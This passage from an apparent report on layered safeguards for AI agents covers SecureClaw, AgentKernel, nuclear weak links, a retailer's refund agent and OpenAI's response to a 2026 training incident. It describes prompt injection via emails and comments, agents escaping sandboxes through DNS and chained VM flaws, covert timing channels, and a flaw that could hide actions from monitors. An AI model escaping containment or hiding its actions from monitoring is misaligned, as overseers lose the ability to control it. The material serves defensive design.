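| Executor | All control over actions, and possibly secrecy of the data it fetches |

SecureClaw therefore replaces one large single point of failure with several small ones. If each of the four trusted components had a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, an attacker would have about a 0.4% chance of controlling at least one. That risk is preferable to relying on a runtime that attackers could misdirect in almost a third of attempts. The tests covered malicious text and a hostile runtime, so only the first row of the table has experimental support, while the other rows follow from the design.

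The gateway can also fail without an attacker. It must identify which fields are sensitive, and when Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of them at random, protected data leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios. When it missed 20%, data leaked in 85. The summaries also release some information by design. Of 122 pairs of documents that differed in one sensitive detail, 35 produced different summaries, mostly because the detail was in ordinary text near the beginning.

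### Parts designed to fail first

Designers of nuclear weapons use the term "weak link" for a component that protects the system. They enclose the firing components in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A strong link, usually a motor-driven switch, keeps the circuit through the barrier open until it receives a long, fixed pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce.

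A severe fire could destroy the strong link and let current through. The designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that stops working under less stress than the strong link. One example is a capacitor that fails at a certain temperature. The designers place the two links close together so that both get equally hot. By the time the fire has damaged the strong link, the weapon can no longer detonate in the normal way.

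The weapon's weak link preserves safety when it fails, unlike the weakest link in an assurance argument, because its failure only stops the weapon from working. The design also benefits from a common cause of failure, because the same fire that threatens the strong link disables the weapon.

The retailer could copy this by making the harness's permission to pay refunds expire after a minute unless a separate service renews it. If that service crashes or loses its connection, the permission lapses and payments stop instead of continuing unchecked. Engineers call this failing closed.

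Weak links are less effective against attackers than against fires. A fire heats both the strong link and the weak link, but an intruder can take over the harness and leave the renewal service running. Weak links in weapons do not prevent deliberate misuse either, so designers use separate code locks for that.

### Whether later layers are independent

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer operating system for agents. The identity layer establishes who is acting, and the perception layer labels and filters incoming text. The cognition layer tracks which stored memories came from untrusted sources. The execution layer limits what a tool can do on the computer.

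They argue that an attacker must defeat all four layers because each one rechecks what it receives from the one before. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a piece of software. Even if the filters miss it, the memory made from it should still carry an "untrusted" label. If that label is also wrong, the execution layer limits the tool to its declared permissions.

Zou and colleagues claim that the layers' enforcement mechanisms are independent, since each layer uses its own method and checks. They expressly do not claim that the layers fail independently. If the identity layer accepts an impostor, the perception layer assigns too much trust, the memory labels are wrong, and the execution layer may grant too much.

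That is a weaker property, and it helps only when the later check uses information the earlier layer did not supply. The retailer's access check and output filter both take the sender's identity from the harness, so they do not meet this condition. A payment company meets it by checking refunds against its own card records.

AgentKernel's permission rule meets this test better than its labels do. An agent receives only the permissions that appear in every applicable policy:

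S_eff = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

If the retailer's developers allow the agent to read every order but its operators allow only the sender's orders, the agent can read only the sender's orders. An excess permission takes effect only if every policy includes it. However, legitimate work is more likely to be blocked, because a single policy that is too narrow is enough to block it.

The design still has two single points of failure, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who steals the signing key of the registry that issues identities can forge any agent's identity, and an agent with a credential from outside the system can bypass all four layers. The paper supports the design with a structured analysis but leaves formal proofs for later, so its claim that rechecking will catch errors has not been formally proven.

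### Defence in depth and its critics

The psychologist James Reason compared defence in depth to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard and each hole a weakness, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, such as an operator's slip. Others come from latent conditions, which designers or managers created earlier and nobody has noticed. The holes also open, close and move as people change the system.

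The DNS misconfiguration at OpenAI in September 2026 fits this pattern well. The wrong setting, which a model in training used to put questions to a public chatbot, was a latent condition. Monitoring raised an alert promptly, but a second safeguard then failed. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

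One objection to defence in depth is that the layers' failures are not independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that duplicate parts may share software, communications, calibration or power. The beta-factor model describes how quickly such sharing reduces the benefit of extra layers. OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and its monitoring had underestimated the seriousness of some of them. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* explains that the monitoring system sometimes treated an agent's failure to get an answer as a sign that the agent had not reached an outside service. Additional monitors using that rule would have made the same mistake.

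Defenders of layered safeguards can reply that a designer should choose layers that fail for different reasons. After the incident, OpenAI added blocks at two separate levels, each meant to be enough on its own. This design is sound if different settings control the two blocks and different people can change them.

Critics also object that every layer adds software and connections. OpenAI had kept some connections open for logging, measurement and authentication, which all help make a system safe. When it set AI agents to attack those connections, the agents found flaws in almost every one of these services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. But some layers, such as blocking a connection or deleting an unused key, make a system simpler and add little that can fail. A filter that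 needs its own server and database key should be used only if its benefit outweighs the risk it adds.

The third objection is that people neglect each layer because they count on the others. A backup can then be broken for months without anyone noticing. Suppose the retailer's output filter has a 2% chance each month of switching to a mode that logs bad replies without blocking them. It is out of order about 1% of the time if the engineers test and repair it monthly, and about 11% of the time if they do so once a year. The remedy is to test each layer with the others switched off, and to treat every case that only the last layer caught as a failure of the earlier ones. This takes discipline because the repairs are due before anything bad has happened.

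On balance, the objections are reasons to choose and test each layer rather than trust the number of layers. Irregular's open network shows how badly a single layer can fail.

### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how it now combines sandboxes, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls. It said the July incident had shown that sandboxing alone is not enough. Three of its measures are directly relevant to weak-link failures.

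**No live internet access in frontier training.** OpenAI's frontier models train with a stored copy of part of the web. Restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and barriers around the whole cluster separate them from the live internet. The separation is incomplete because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports. The measure covers only training and most evaluations. Some deployed systems need outside access to do their jobs, as the retailer's agent needs email. OpenAI gives its deployed models wider access and relies more on alignment and system-level controls for them.

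OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November, can halt a research job within 35 seconds. It gives every job an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue and stops producing output once someone has ordered a stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the delay comes from storing permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI put the check in this software because it is centralised and fairly uniform, while research code changes constantly. The same reasoning favours a small guard over a complex component. Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, models produce nothing. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research and would soon extend to other work. Control Room could not stop models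 running outside the system, so OpenAI also looks for those.

**Required safety cases.** Every research job that runs a model as an agent must have an approved safety case. Guidelines that OpenAI published in September would give several senior managers a veto over each case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In the same guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is difficult. Control Room can confirm that someone has approved a case, but not that it is sound.

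The 35 seconds are counted from when the stop order arrives. Under rules from August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a serious violation. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A suspected violation could therefore continue for about an hour. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face incident in July. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident, its new monitoring raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But an hour would be far too slow against the thieves who exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and only limits on what each key can access help against an attack that quick.

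The evidence for these measures varies:

- OpenAI's attacking agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that models process. Some escaped by combining several flaws in virtual machines, and others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating the timing of the hardware. OpenAI fixed what they found. This is good evidence that the testing was serious, though stronger models may find more.
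- The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further flaws in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.
- The July replay tested safeguards that OpenAI had improved after studying the incident, so it shows little about a new kind of escape.
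- For Control Room, OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

### The retailer's worst case, before and after

Suppose the retailer starts with the support manager's credentials and an open network. Its database holds 500,000 orders worth 40 pounds each. It then makes these changes:

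- The servers can connect only to the mail and payment services.
- A separate credential service issues keys for one email at a time. It identifies the sender from the mail provider's own records, and stops issuing keys once the agent has opened 2,000 orders in a day, about twice the normal number.
- The payment company stops unapproved refunds at a total of 2,000 pounds a day.
- After either limit is reached, the agent stays off until a person restarts it.

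| What fails | Worst case before | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a malicious email | 500,000 orders exposed, 20 million pounds paid out | No other customer's order exposed, 120 pounds paid out |
| An attacker controls the agent's server for a day | The same | 2,000 orders, 2,000 pounds |
| The attacker stays for 30 days, just below both limits | The same | Almost 60,000 orders and 60,000 pounds |
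| An attacker controls the credential service | Not applicable | 500,000 orders, 2,000 pounds a day |

The "after" column is based on the assumption that an attacker on the server can still get data out, for example by writing to the company and having the server reply with other customers' orders. The third row shows why monitoring is still needed with the limits in place. A rush of ordinary enquiries on a busy day could also trigger the limits and switch the agent off.

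The last row resembles SecureClaw's table, since the new guard has become the place where a failure costs most. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of taking over the agent's server and a 0.5% chance of taking over the credential service, and that staff notice either within a day. Before the changes, the expected loss from a server takeover was 5% × 500,000 = 25,000 orders a year. Afterwards the total is

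(5% × 2,000) + (0.5% × 500,000) = 100 + 2,500 = 2,600 orders.

The credential service accounts for almost all of what remains. If the retailer moved 90% of its orders to an archive that the service cannot open, the total would fall to about 350.

The expected payout falls from 1 million pounds a year to about 110 pounds, assuming the payment company has set its limit correctly. If there is an independent 1% chance that the limit is missing, the expected payout rises to about 1,150 pounds, mostly because of the rare case in which an attacker controls the credential service while no limit is in force.
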